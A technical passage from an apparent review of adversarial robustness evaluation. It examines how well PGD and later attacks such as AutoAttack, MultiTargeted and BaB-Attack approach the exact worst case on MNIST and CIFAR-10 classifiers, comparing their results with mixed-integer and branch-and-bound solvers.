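| Output | True class | One other class | Each of the remaining eight | Loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 1.20 | right |
| B | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 1.20 | wrong |
| C | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 2.21 | right |
| D | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.71 | wrong |

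Outputs A and B have the same loss, but only B is a successful attack. Outputs C and D follow an example from *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023). C has about three times the loss of D, but only D is adversarial, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy will choose C and miss D. A vulnerable network could therefore look robust on that image even if the attacker solved the inner maximisation perfectly.

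Robey and colleagues propose maximising a difference between logits instead. For each wrong class, the attacker looks for the perturbation that raises that class's score furthest above the true class's score, and keeps the one with the largest difference. If the true maximum of this difference is positive, the perturbation that reaches it is an adversarial example, and if it is negative, none exists. With ten classes, this takes nine searches per image, and each can still get stuck at a local maximum.

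On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, switching to a logit-based loss exposed few hidden failures. But when final losses fall in the ambiguous range, small differences between runs can change how many answers are correct. This may have happened with a CIFAR-10 network in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019). Lengthening the attack to 100 steps lowered its accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, which suggests that individual runs had nearly levelled off. With 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, accuracy was 52.9%. This was measured on a subset of 1,000 images, so sampling error of one or two percentage points could explain part of the difference.

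### What one run predicts

Restarts are good evidence about what more restarts would find. If r runs are independent and use the same attack, each is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the last one beats all the others is at most 1/r. Cordeiro de Amorim proves a slightly tighter bound for clustering. After 100,000 runs, the next has at most a 1 in 100,001 chance of setting a new record. Adding up these chances over the first 100,000 runs gives an expected total of at most about 12 records, counting the first run. The attacker would need more than 270,000 runs in total to expect one more.

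This reasoning works for any distribution of losses, including one in which a rare run far exceeds the rest. Concentrated losses also indicate how large the improvements from restarts are. When 100,000 final losses form a narrow cluster, the next one will almost certainly fall inside it, and the best will be only slightly higher than a typical one. A single run therefore estimates well the highest loss that many more runs of the same attack would reach on that image. Skipping restarts during training lowers the loss the attack reaches on such images only slightly.

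The prediction no longer holds if the attacker changes the loss function, the step size, the number of steps or how starting points are drawn. When Mosbach and colleagues increased the step size from 2.55 to 50 (out of 255) and the number of steps from 40 to 200, still with one start, accuracy fell from 62.4% to 29.1% on the logit-pairing network and from 95.2% to 92.7% on the adversarially trained network.

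## Have later gradient attacks found much higher losses on robust networks?

More restarts of PGD can't test the first-order claim, which is about other attacks. Mądry and colleagues released the weights of the networks from their MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenges by the end of 2017, and other researchers have tried many different attacks on them. The MNIST leaderboard stayed open until May 2022.

### Years of attacks on two networks

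The table combines the MNIST leaderboard of Madry and colleagues and the *CIFAR10 challenge* leaderboard with later results on the same networks. The clean accuracies and AutoAttack results come from *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). The FAB, MultiTargeted and tuned PGD results come from *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019).

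| Attack | MNIST accuracy (ε = 0.3) | CIFAR-10 accuracy (ε = 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.53% | 87.14% |
| FGSM | 96.36% | 55.55% |
| PGD, one start | 92.52% | 47.04% |
| PGD, 50 restarts (MNIST) or 10 (CIFAR-10) | 89.62% | 45.21% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack (2018) | 88.79% | 44.71% |
| FAB (2019) | – | 44.51% |
| Tuned PGD, 1,000 steps, 1,800 restarts (MNIST) or 180 (CIFAR-10) (2019) | 88.21% | 44.51% |
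| MultiTargeted combined with PGD (2019) | 88.36% | 44.03% |
| AutoAttack (2020) | 88.50% | 44.04% |
| PGD from output-diversified starts, tuned (2020) | 88.13% | 44.00% |
| Guided Local Attack (2021) | 88.00% | – |

Together, later attacks lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on MNIST and 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 beyond what PGD achieved with a moderate number of restarts, so neither network's accuracy collapsed. On MNIST, PGD itself came within 0.2 points of the best attack, but it needed 1.8 million gradient steps per digit.

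The gaps look larger if we count only the images that an attack can break. On MNIST, the best attack broke 1,053 digits that the network classifies correctly when clean. One PGD run was a poor substitute, since it broke 601, or 57% as many. PGD with 50 restarts broke 891. On CIFAR-10, one PGD run was a decent substitute. It broke 4,010 images, or 93% as many as the 4,314 broken by the best attack.

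These figures are accuracies, but the first-order claim is about loss. An attack can make a network misclassify an image without reaching a higher cross-entropy loss than an attack that fails. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, and found that adversarially trained ones could have similar average loss curves under PGD but quite different robust accuracies. Testing whether PGD misses higher losses therefore requires comparing the losses directly.

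### A better step size finds higher loss

Croce and Hein made that comparison while building AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. They suspected that PGD's fixed step size was limiting the attack. Large steps cover the box quickly but overshoot the loss maxima, while small steps increase the loss accurately but stay close to the starting point.

Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), begins with steps of 2ε, the full width of the box. It checks its progress at set points, the first after 22% of its steps. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point found so far. It also halves the step size if it did not do so at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. Each move includes a fraction of the previous one, a common technique called momentum.

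Croce and Hein compared APGD with PGD on 1,000 test images per network. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from Mądry and colleagues, and others trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. To make the comparison fair, they ran PGD with momentum, 1,000 steps and seven step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε. On every network, PGD's average cross-entropy loss levelled off below APGD's at every step size.

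This weakens one of the 2017 observations. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss level off quickly from every starting point, which suggested that each run had reached a local maximum. But a run can also level off because its steps are the wrong size to increase the loss further, and runs with the same step size will then tend to stop early together.

However, the higher losses did not cause many more misclassifications. Across 43 networks trained to resist perturbations within the box, average accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version of PGD and 54.00% under APGD with the same loss. Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) also improved on classical PGD without extra computation by drawing its step sizes at random.

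### A different loss

Changing the loss had a larger effect. When APGD used a loss that Croce and Hein designed, the same 43 networks had an average accuracy of 48.53%, more than five points lower than with cross-entropy. Much of this difference comes from a few networks on which cross-entropy fails badly, but cross-entropy's underlying weakness is not limited to those networks.

Cross-entropy depends on the scale of the logits. Suppose a three-class network gives the true class a score of 5 and the others 3 and 1, so the loss is 0.14. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves all predictions unchanged, but the loss drops to about 10^-87. A computer working at ordinary precision rounds this to zero, and the gradient with it, so PGD no longer knows which way to move. The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss removes the dependence on scale:

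```
DLR = (highest wrong score − true score) / (highest score − third-highest score)
```

In the example it equals (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5 both before and after the multiplication. It is positive exactly when the network is wrong, so an attacker who maximises it is directly trying to cause a misclassification.

*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes another drawback of cross-entropy, unrelated to rounding. The cross-entropy gradient lowers the true class's score while raising the score of every wrong class in proportion to its current probability. But an attacker needs only one wrong class to overtake the true one, and raising several at once may not raise any of them enough. The paper proposes a loss equal to the probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the true class. Its gradient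 concentrates more on that one wrong class as the two probabilities approach each other. On 29 networks from the top of public leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet, the attack using this loss consistently outperformed the other single attacks tested.

No single loss seems to be best in every case. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes switching losses partway through a PGD run. Combining cross-entropy with a logit difference lowered accuracy by a further 1.05 points on average, and combining cross-entropy with DLR lowered accuracy by 1.39.

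Limiting the first-order claim to attacks that use the gradient of cross-entropy could make it defensible, but also nearly useless as a security guarantee, because an attacker can choose any loss. Mądry and colleagues also tried a logit-based loss themselves and offered the results as support for the claim.

### One run for each wrong class

Gowal and colleagues found that an untargeted loss can create misleading peaks even when the network's scores have none. For example, a linear network might have three classes and a perturbation u between −1 and 1, with the first wrong class trailing the true class by 1.5 − u and the second trailing it by 1.5 + 2u. An attack that maximises the margin loss, which is the highest wrong score minus the true score, always helps whichever wrong class is closer. A run that starts right of zero helps the first class and ends at u = 1, where that class still trails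 by 0.5. A run that starts left of zero helps the second class and ends at u = −1, where that class leads by 0.5 and the attack succeeds.

A random start fails half the time here, so two random starts both fail a quarter of the time. An attacker can instead make one run for each wrong class, maximising only that class's lead over the true class. This always succeeds because each lead is a straight slope with a single highest point. The false peak appears only when the loss takes the maximum of the two leads. In the earlier two-pixel example, by contrast, the network's hidden units created the false peak.

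This is the idea behind MultiTargeted, which targets a different wrong class on each restart. Gowal and colleagues prove that if the network is linear throughout the box, one run per wrong class finds the optimal attack. They also tested PGD with two restarts on a million random three-class linear classifiers. It found an adversarial example in 96.16% of the cases where one existed, but in only 92.39% of those where just one of the two wrong classes could overtake the true class. A more robust network has fewer wrong classes within the attacker's reach, so PGD may become less reliable as networks improve.

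Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks are fairly close to linear within the small box around an image. On four such networks, additional PGD restarts stopped helping, while MultiTargeted found further adversarial examples with the same number of gradient steps. With one restart per class, MultiTargeted did better than ordinary PGD with hundreds of restarts.

The result was reversed on the MNIST challenge network. With the same computation, PGD lowered accuracy to 88.21% and MultiTargeted to 88.43%. Gowal and colleagues measured how the logits' gradients vary around test digits and found this network far from linear. On such a network, even a search that targets one class can run into many local maxima, so it is better to spend the computation on restarts.

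### Starts that differ in what the network outputs

Tashiro and colleagues kept PGD's loss but began each run with the two gradient steps described in the previous section. These steps push the network's output in a random direction, so one start may shift it towards "cat" and the next towards "truck". Two ordinary PGD steps, by contrast, leave the network's outputs almost as similar across runs as uniformly random starts do.

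After tuning, the attack lowered accuracy on the CIFAR-10 challenge network to 44.00% using 3,000 gradient steps per image. Tuned PGD from ordinary starts had reached 44.51% using 180,000 steps. The difference is about 50 images, which a very large number of restarts had failed to break. On an ImageNet network, the new starts lowered accuracy from 43.5% to 42.3% with the same amount of computation.

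Tashiro and colleagues also saw little improvement on MNIST, and suggested that their method helps most when a network is highly non-linear. The measurements by Gowal and colleagues suggest the opposite, because the CIFAR-10 networks were closer to linear around each image than the MNIST networks. A simpler explanation fits both sets of results. If a network is almost linear within the box, the starting point mainly determines which wrong class a run moves towards, and both methods make different runs move towards different classes.

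### Searching without the gradient

AutoAttack runs APGD once on cross-entropy and nine times on a targeted version of DLR, with a different wrong class each time. Its other two attacks are the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) and Square Attack. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. It treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the current point and moves towards it. Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that move the network's scores towards a wrong class. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

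On the CIFAR-10 challenge network, FAB reduced accuracy to 44.75%, close to the gradient attacks, while Square Attack reduced it only to 53.10%. Later researchers sometimes omit FAB. For example, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves it out as too weak against the networks under test.

MNIST again behaved differently. Both versions of APGD left the challenge network with 90.57% accuracy, but Square Attack, with 5,000 random trials, left 88.56%. Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested. Although it uses less information than PGD, it found about 200 more adversarial digits on the challenge network than APGD did in 100-step runs. The threshold filters that Mądry and colleagues found in one of their MNIST networks may explain this, since they make the gradient zero for many pixels that matter.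 PGD did eventually lower accuracy to 88.21%, so it could find most of these examples, but only with far more computation.

### Small drops and collapses

Croce and Hein then ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from papers that proposed defences. Accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for all but one network. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 percentage points for 8.

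They list individual results for 46 of these networks. For 35 of them, the new accuracy was within 10 points of the published one, with a median drop of about 3 points. The other 11 lost between 11.5 and 64 points. Some of the published figures came from weak attacks or from only part of the test set, so these drops do not measure PGD's shortcomings alone. Comparing separate attacks on the same network is fairer, and the table does this for five CIFAR-10 networks.

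| Training method | APGD on cross-entropy | APGD on DLR, one class at a time | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.04% |
| TRADES (ε = 0.031) | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.08% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 61.74% | 59.54% | 59.53% |
| Feature scattering | 64.42% | 37.29% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.40% | 37.54% | 36.45% |

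Cross-entropy attacks overestimate robustness by at most about two points on the first three networks, but by about 28 and 35 points on the last two. An evaluator who relied on them would rank the two least robust networks above the other three. The last two networks show a form of gradient masking, in which the cross-entropy gradient fails to lead attacks to adversarial examples that exist. A poor step size does not explain the large errors, because APGD is already a better optimiser than PGD.

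The collapses are relevant to adversarial training because feature scattering and adversarial interpolation are both variants of it that change how the developer generates the training perturbations. The first-order claim holds approximately for networks trained on ordinary PGD examples, but it doesn't automatically extend to everything called adversarial training.

### The gap in 2026

AutoAttack has since become the usual test of robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists each network's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. In April 2026, its leading CIFAR-10 network had 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack, and RobustBench listed no attack that lowered its accuracy further.

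For 11 of the listed networks, adding MultiTargeted to AutoAttack in the original evaluation lowered accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.13 points. Larger gaps occur when developers attach an unusual component to an adversarially trained network. One network with a differential-equation block had 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but 64.20% when the attacker also used perturbations computed on the network from which it was built. For most other entries the two figures are identical, which may only mean that nobody has reported a stronger attack.

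RobustBench doesn't list results for plain PGD, but recent papers often report accuracy under both PGD and AutoAttack. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), one of the CIFAR-10 networks used for comparison has 53.92% accuracy under 20-step PGD, 51.75% under 100-step PGD and 49.10% under AutoAttack. The 100-step attack broke 93% as many images as AutoAttack did, the same share that a single PGD run achieved on the 2017 CIFAR-10 network. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy gap between 100-step PGD and AutoAttack was 2.85 points.

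The same results show that attacks with nearly equal scores can miss different images. An attack with a logit-based loss left the CIFAR-10 network with 51.78% accuracy, almost the same as 100-step PGD. Accuracy fell to 50.38% when an image counted as broken if any of the simpler attacks succeeded, so the other attacks had broken about 140 images that 100-step PGD had not.

Attacks can now close most of the gap with little computation. According to *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026), a loss designed to limit rounding errors achieves results comparable to AutoAttack's in 100 iterations instead of 4,900. Faulty software can also cause weak results. *AttackBench* (2024) compared more than 100 attack implementations in over 800 configurations. It found that very few outperformed all the others, and traced some of the failures to errors in the code.

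### Is a gap of a few points small?

The case for the first-order claim is that the best attacks now give very similar results. MultiTargeted, AutoAttack and output-diversified PGD reduced the CIFAR-10 challenge network's accuracy to 44.03%, 44.04% and 44.00%, although they use different losses, targets and starting points. When Gowal and colleagues pooled the successes of tuned PGD, MultiTargeted and the combination of the two, accuracy stayed at 44.03%, so the attacks were mostly breaking the same images. This is much better evidence than similar results across PGD runs, because these attacks do not have all the same weaknesses, but there could still be adversarial examples that all of them miss.

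PGD's errors are nearly always in the same direction, which is evidence against the claim. Croce and Hein compared five random restarts of APGD on the DLR loss with nine runs that each targeted a different class. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted runs found a lower accuracy for 35 of 36 networks. If random restarts explored the box well, changing the target would help on some networks and hurt on others. The targeted runs used more computation, but that is not the whole explanation, because Gowal and colleagues observed stagnation at equal computation.

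Many restarts can miss an adversarial example that another attack finds easily, because the example's basin of attraction depends on the loss as well as the network. For 180 restarts to miss an example, its basin must typically cover no more than about 2% of the starting points. In the three-class example above, the successful corner attracts half of all starts under the margin loss, and every start once the attacker targets the right class. Restarts under a single loss keep sampling the same basins, so their agreement is weak evidence about what a different loss would reach.

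Two or three points are few compared with the roughly 40 that adversarial training gains on CIFAR-10, and PGD was good enough to reveal that gain. But many of the differences between competing defences are no larger than two or three points. Gowal and colleagues tested two adversarially trained ImageNet networks, one of which had extra "denoising" blocks. The denoising network appeared more robust under PGD, but the two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted.

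## How far does gradient search fall short of the exact worst case?

An exact solver can show whether the best attacks are all missing the same adversarial examples, because for each image it either finds one or proves that none exists. Comparing solvers with PGD is the most direct test of the near-optimality claim, although solvers can only handle fairly small networks.

Solvers need linear formulas, and cross-entropy isn't linear, so they usually search for a negative logit margin or for the adversarial example closest to the image. The comparison therefore shows how often PGD misses an adversarial example, but not how much higher the cross-entropy loss could have gone.

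### Encoding a ReLU network

A ReLU unit is on when it passes its input through and off when it outputs zero. If we knew which units were on, every logit would be a linear function of the pixels. Finding the worst perturbation would then be a linear program, which computers can solve quickly and exactly. But units switch on and off as the perturbation moves around the box.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) let the solver choose the on/off pattern by giving each undecided unit a variable that must be 0 (off) or 1 (on). The problem is called a mixed-integer program because it combines these whole-number variables with continuous ones such as pixel values.

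Let z be a unit's input, h its output and a its on/off variable. The solver also needs limits on the input, so let l be a value that z never falls below inside the box, and u a value that it never exceeds. When l is negative and u is positive, five constraints reproduce the ReLU exactly:

```
h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u · a
h ≤ z − l · (1 − a)
a is 0 or 1
```

The unit h1 in the earlier two-pixel network shows how the constraints work. Its input z is x1 + x2 − 0.9, and each pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so l is −0.1 and u is 0.3. If a = 0, the third constraint becomes h ≤ 0, so h must be 0 by the first constraint and z ≤ 0 by the second. If a = 1, the fourth constraint becomes h ≤ z, so h must equal z by the second constraint and z ≥ 0 by the first.

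Both hidden units of that network are undecided, which gives four patterns and therefore four linear programs.

| h1 | h2 | Sum of the two pixels | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 0.9 or more | 0.5 |
| off | on | 0.9 or less | −1 |
| on | on | exactly 0.9 | 2 |
| off | off | exactly 0.9 | 2 |

Seven in eight PGD runs miss the adversarial example with a margin of −1. The solver is guaranteed to find it because the four patterns cover the whole box.

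A unit that is always on or always off within the box needs no variable. Tjeng and colleagues tested one MNIST network with 4,804 hidden units, of which only 121 on average were undecided at ε = 0.1. To find the limits l and u, they first used interval arithmetic, which carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network layer by layer. They then solved linear programs to tighten the limits of units that were still undecided. Computing the limits for the box around each digit, instead of for all valid images, cut the average time per digit from 58 seconds to 3.5.

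### Branch and bound

Even 121 undecided units allow about 10^36 patterns, so the solver has to rule out most of them without checking them individually. It begins by letting every a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. This relaxed problem allows every real perturbation and also some impossible unit outputs, so its lowest margin is never above the true lowest margin. If the relaxed margin is positive, no adversarial example exists. If it is negative, the solver splits the problem into two cases, one with an undecided unit on and one with it off, and computes a new bound for each.

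A second two-pixel network shows the procedure, with the same image and the same box:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
score of true class  = 2.5
score of other class = 10·h1 + 10·h2
```

Both inputs range from −0.2 to 0.2. If a is fractional, the constraints allow each unit to output up to (z + 0.2)/2, which is more than a real ReLU outputs except at the two ends of the range.

| Case | Lower bound on the margin | Outcome |
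|---|---|---|
| Whole box | −0.5 | split on h1 |
| h1 off | 0.5 | safe |
| h1 on | −0.5 | split on h2 |
| h1 on, h2 off | 0.5 | safe |
| h1 on, h2 on | 0.5 | safe |

The bound for the whole box is negative only because the relaxed units output more than real ones can. After two splits, every remaining case has a positive bound, which proves that the network is robust on this image. The solver never had to split the case where h1 is off. On a large network, settling a case early can eliminate a very large number of patterns. Tjeng and colleagues got an answer without any splitting for over 95% of digits on the 4,804-unit network.

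At worst, each undecided unit still doubles the number of cases to check, as expected for an NP-complete problem. Researchers therefore set a time limit, and some images remain unresolved.

### The closest adversarial example on a tiny network

Carlini, Katz and colleagues measured how close a gradient attack comes to the smallest perturbation that changes a network's classification in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017). They used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the nearest adversarial example instead of the highest loss inside a fixed box. They trained two versions of an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units, one ordinarily and one with the method of Mądry and colleagues. For each version, they ran 90 searches, targeting each of the nine wrong classes for ten digits. They then used Reluplex, an exact solver, to find the true smallest distance to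 within 0.001.

With distance measured as the largest change to any pixel, the solver finished 38 searches on the ordinary network and 81 on the adversarially trained one. On the adversarially trained network, the attack needed an average distance of 0.211, while the true minimum averaged 0.193. On each network, the exact answer was on average 11.6% closer to the original image than the attack's. Carlini and colleagues concluded that iterative attacks are nearly optimal, and that this supports Mądry and colleagues' idea that first-order attacks are "universal".

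That is a reasonable reading of the average, but a gap of this size can matter in a fixed box. If ε is 0.2 and the nearest adversarial example is 0.193 away, an attack that only finds one at 0.211 will fail and the image will look robust. The average also excludes the unfinished searches and covers only ten digits.

The individual results are less favourable. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% closer than the adversarial example the attack found, and for an image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the difference ranged from 21% to 47% across target classes. In the most extreme cases, the gradient at first led away from the best solution, as it did for Run A in the two-pixel example. Taking a random step before starting the attack did not help much, but when Carlini and colleagues first took a small step towards the known solution, gradient descent reached it.

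So the better solution's basin of attraction came close to the original image, but random steps rarely landed in it. The earlier basin-size calculation shows why restarts are inefficient here. Targeting different classes may not help much either, because when the attack did badly for one class, it often did badly for others.

Mądry and colleagues cited the same experiment in their conference paper as independent evidence for adversarial training. On the 35 searches that the solver finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the average smallest distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a 4.2-fold increase that can't be an artefact of a weak attack.

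### How many images does PGD miss?

Tjeng and colleagues applied exact methods to much larger networks and counted failures over the full MNIST test set. The table shows the five networks for which they determined whether an attack could succeed on each digit. Four of these used certifiable training, which lowers a provable upper limit on the worst-case loss instead of the loss that an attack reaches. The error rates include digits that the network gets wrong without an attack, but the last column excludes them.

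| Network | ε | Error under PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable digits that PGD broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certifiably trained | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 222 of 249 (89%) |
| Certifiably trained | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 531 of 645 (82%) |
| Certifiably trained | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 1,130 of 1,439 (79%) |
| Certifiably trained | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 1,309 of 2,285 (57%) |
| Adversarially trained | 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% | 501 of 572 (88%) |

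PGD's estimate of the error rate is off by less than one percentage point at ε = 0.1 and by almost ten points at ε = 0.4, where PGD misses more than four in ten of the vulnerable digits. Each row is a different network, so the trend could reflect differences in training as well as in ε.

How much this counts against PGD depends on how thorough the attack was. Tjeng and colleagues call it "a strong first-order attack" but don't give the number of steps or restarts. Their appendix on missed examples describes runs from a single random start. A single run was also a poor substitute for the best attacks on the 2017 MNIST network.

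The appendix sorts digits by the distance to their nearest adversarial example, which the solver had computed exactly. PGD nearly always succeeded when that distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached ε. If the nearest adversarial example is barely inside the box, its basin of attraction is probably small.

Because of this pattern, the misses weaken the near-optimality claim less than we would expect from the counts. An adversarial example that appears only at the edge of the box probably has a margin just below zero, and PGD may have stopped just above zero, with almost the same loss. But the pattern is a problem for evaluations based on accuracy. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a developer could make a network look robust to PGD by training it to have many adversarial examples at distances just below ε.

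### Stronger attacks on the same networks

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested two of the CIFAR-10 networks from that study in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*. They attacked each network with AutoAttack, MultiTargeted PGD and PGD from output-diversified starts, running both PGD attacks with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts. They then ran a modern verifier, a program that tries to prove robustness, on every image that survived.

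| CIFAR-10 network | ε | Images broken by PGD in the earlier study | Images broken by the stronger attacks | Images left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, certifiably trained | 2/255 | 909 | 1,071 | 0 |
| Residual, certifiably trained | 8/255 | 359 | 463 | 1 |

On the small network, the stronger attacks found an adversarial example for every image that had one. On the residual network, they missed at most one such image. The earlier PGD attack missed 15% of the vulnerable images on the small network and about 22% on the residual one. These were failures of that particular attack, and better losses, starting points and restarts removed them. Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, may account for some of the stronger attacks' successes.

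Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, used interval arithmetic to train networks whose robustness could be certified. They tested these networks with an attack of intermediate strength, PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts, and ran the solver formulation of Tjeng and colleagues for up to ten minutes per image. If neither the solver nor a simpler linear program gave an answer in time, they counted the image as vulnerable, so the verified error in the table can be too high but not too low.

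| Dataset | ε | Error under PGD | Verified upper limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 2.11% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 6.12% | 8.05% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 10.34% | 14.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 45.09% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 65.23% | 67.96% |

On MNIST, PGD missed at most 12 of the 10,000 digits at ε = 0.1 and at most 454 at ε = 0.4. The uncertainty again grows with the size of the box, though some of the difference may come from images that the solver couldn't settle.

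One of the misses at ε = 0.1 is an 8 from the MNIST test set. All ten PGD runs ended at images that the network still classified as an 8, but the solver found an allowed perturbation that changed the classification to a 2. Gowal and colleagues plotted the loss on a plane through the original image, the best PGD result and the solver's solution. The adversarial region occupied only a corner of the allowed part of this plane.

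They gave two explanations for such misses. The first is that PGD can keep bouncing between the edges of the box without reaching the corner if its steps don't become small enough. A better step-size schedule, such as Auto-PGD's, might fix this. The second is that the gradient pointed away from the corner over a large part of the plane. Smaller steps would only follow this misleading gradient more accurately, so the attacker would need a different starting point or loss.

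### Images that nobody could settle

The networks on which strong attacks were essentially exact had certifiable training. Zhang and colleagues also tested six networks without purely certifiable training, two on MNIST and four on CIFAR-10. Five had adversarial training, in one case mixed with a certifiable method. The paper's main text also describes the sixth as adversarially trained, but the appendix says it had ordinary training.

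The same attacks found adversarial examples for 13,430 images across the six networks. Another 3,200 survived every attack, but the verifier couldn't prove them safe. Zhang and colleagues built a new search, BaB-Attack, for these hard cases. Like an exact solver, it searches over patterns of which units are on or off, but it is designed to find an adversarial example quickly instead of accounting for every pattern.

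One part of BaB-Attack starts with the whole box and divides it into cases. It fixes eight units at a time, splitting each case it explores into 256, and computes lower bounds on the margin for all of them on a graphics processor. It discards the cases with positive bounds and samples from the rest, favouring those with the lowest bounds. It then gives the most promising cases to a mixed-integer solver, which has far fewer undecided units to handle.

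The other part starts from perturbations that almost succeeded, most of which initially come from PGD. It fixes the units on which their patterns agree and lets the solver choose new settings for the rest.

BaB-Attack broke 88 of the 3,200 images, or 2.8%. A standard mixed-integer solver with the same one-hour limit per image broke 56. BaB-Attack was also faster, averaging 167 seconds per success on the larger MNIST network, compared with 2,210 seconds for the solver.

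These counts put limits on the share of vulnerable images that the earlier attacks had already broken. That share was 99.3% if the 88 were the only vulnerable images left, but only 81% if all 3,200 were vulnerable. The range is much narrower for the smaller MNIST network, because only 47 of its images were hard cases and BaB-Attack broke 20 of them. The earlier attacks had broken between 97% and 99% of that network's vulnerable digits.

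The low success rate on the hard cases is weak evidence that most are safe. BaB-Attack can run out of time before reaching the right pattern, so its failure on an image doesn't prove that the image is safe. The verifier's failure to prove an image safe doesn't show that it is vulnerable either, because the verifier's bounds may be too loose.

Zhang and colleagues also compared margins on images that no attack broke. On all four networks they plotted, BaB-Attack reached noticeably smaller margins than the attacks that search over pixels. This comparison tests near-optimality more directly than counting broken images does. It shows that even after hundreds of restarts, gradient attacks had not reached the lowest margin in the box, although the smaller margins BaB-Attack found did not change the prediction either.

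The new search often succeeded close to where gradient attacks had stopped. On the larger MNIST network, searching down from the whole box broke 6 images. Adding the search around near misses raised this to 31, and the full method reached 32. PGD had often found a useful starting pattern but could not switch the right combination of units from there. Switching several units at once can lower the margin even when small gradient steps lead elsewhere.

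### A convex attack on a shallow network

Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019) found a much larger gap in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units on MNIST, using the method of Mądry and colleagues at ε = 0.3. Of 800 digits drawn at random from those on which PGD had failed, their own attack broke 244 (30.5%). It also succeeded on 297 of 300 digits that PGD had broken.

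Awasthi and colleagues' attack uses the fact that a ReLU's output equals half the sum of its input and the input's absolute value. The absolute value of z is the largest value of y·z for any y between −1 and 1. With one hidden layer, the attacker's objective therefore contains products of pixel changes and the variables y, which makes the problem hard to solve. They replaced each number in a product with a vector, and each product with an inner product between vectors. This gives a semidefinite program, a convex problem in which any local optimum is also global. They solved it, used random projections to turn the vectors back into pixel changes, and kept the best result.

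This attack doesn't follow the gradient of the network's loss, so it can succeed where that gradient points the wrong way. But it was at a disadvantage in the experiment, where the researchers tried only one wrong class per digit (the one with the second-highest score) because each program took about 200 seconds on a desktop computer.

The 30.5% is still hard to interpret. Awasthi and colleagues don't report how many steps or restarts PGD used, and the stronger attacks on the CIFAR-10 networks show how much these settings can matter. Their formula also limits the change to each pixel but doesn't require the result to stay within the valid brightness range. If their PGD attack did stay within that range, it searched a smaller set of images than the formula allows.

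By comparison, the exact solver of Tjeng and colleagues found adversarial examples for only 0.8% of the digits that survived PGD on their adversarially trained network. That network had two hidden layers, and the perturbation box was a third as wide. The shallow network shows that a single PGD result can be badly wrong even after adversarial training, but it doesn't show how a well-tuned set of attacks would have done.

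### What solvers can settle now

Exact methods progressed quickly in the late 2010s. Reluplex often timed out on the tiny network of Carlini and colleagues, while Tjeng and colleagues reached an answer for all but 0.31% of test images on a residual network with 107,496 hidden units. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues verified a certifiably trained CIFAR-10 network with about 230,000 hidden units. They also trained a network with 1.8 million hidden units on downscaled ImageNet images, but an exact solver was too slow for it. Interval arithmetic alone showed that its error rate was at most 93.87%, and PGD showed that it was at least 90.88%.

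The training method affects what solvers can settle more than network size does. The table shows how many correctly classified images were still undecided after the strong attacks and the verifier, based on results from Zhang and colleagues.

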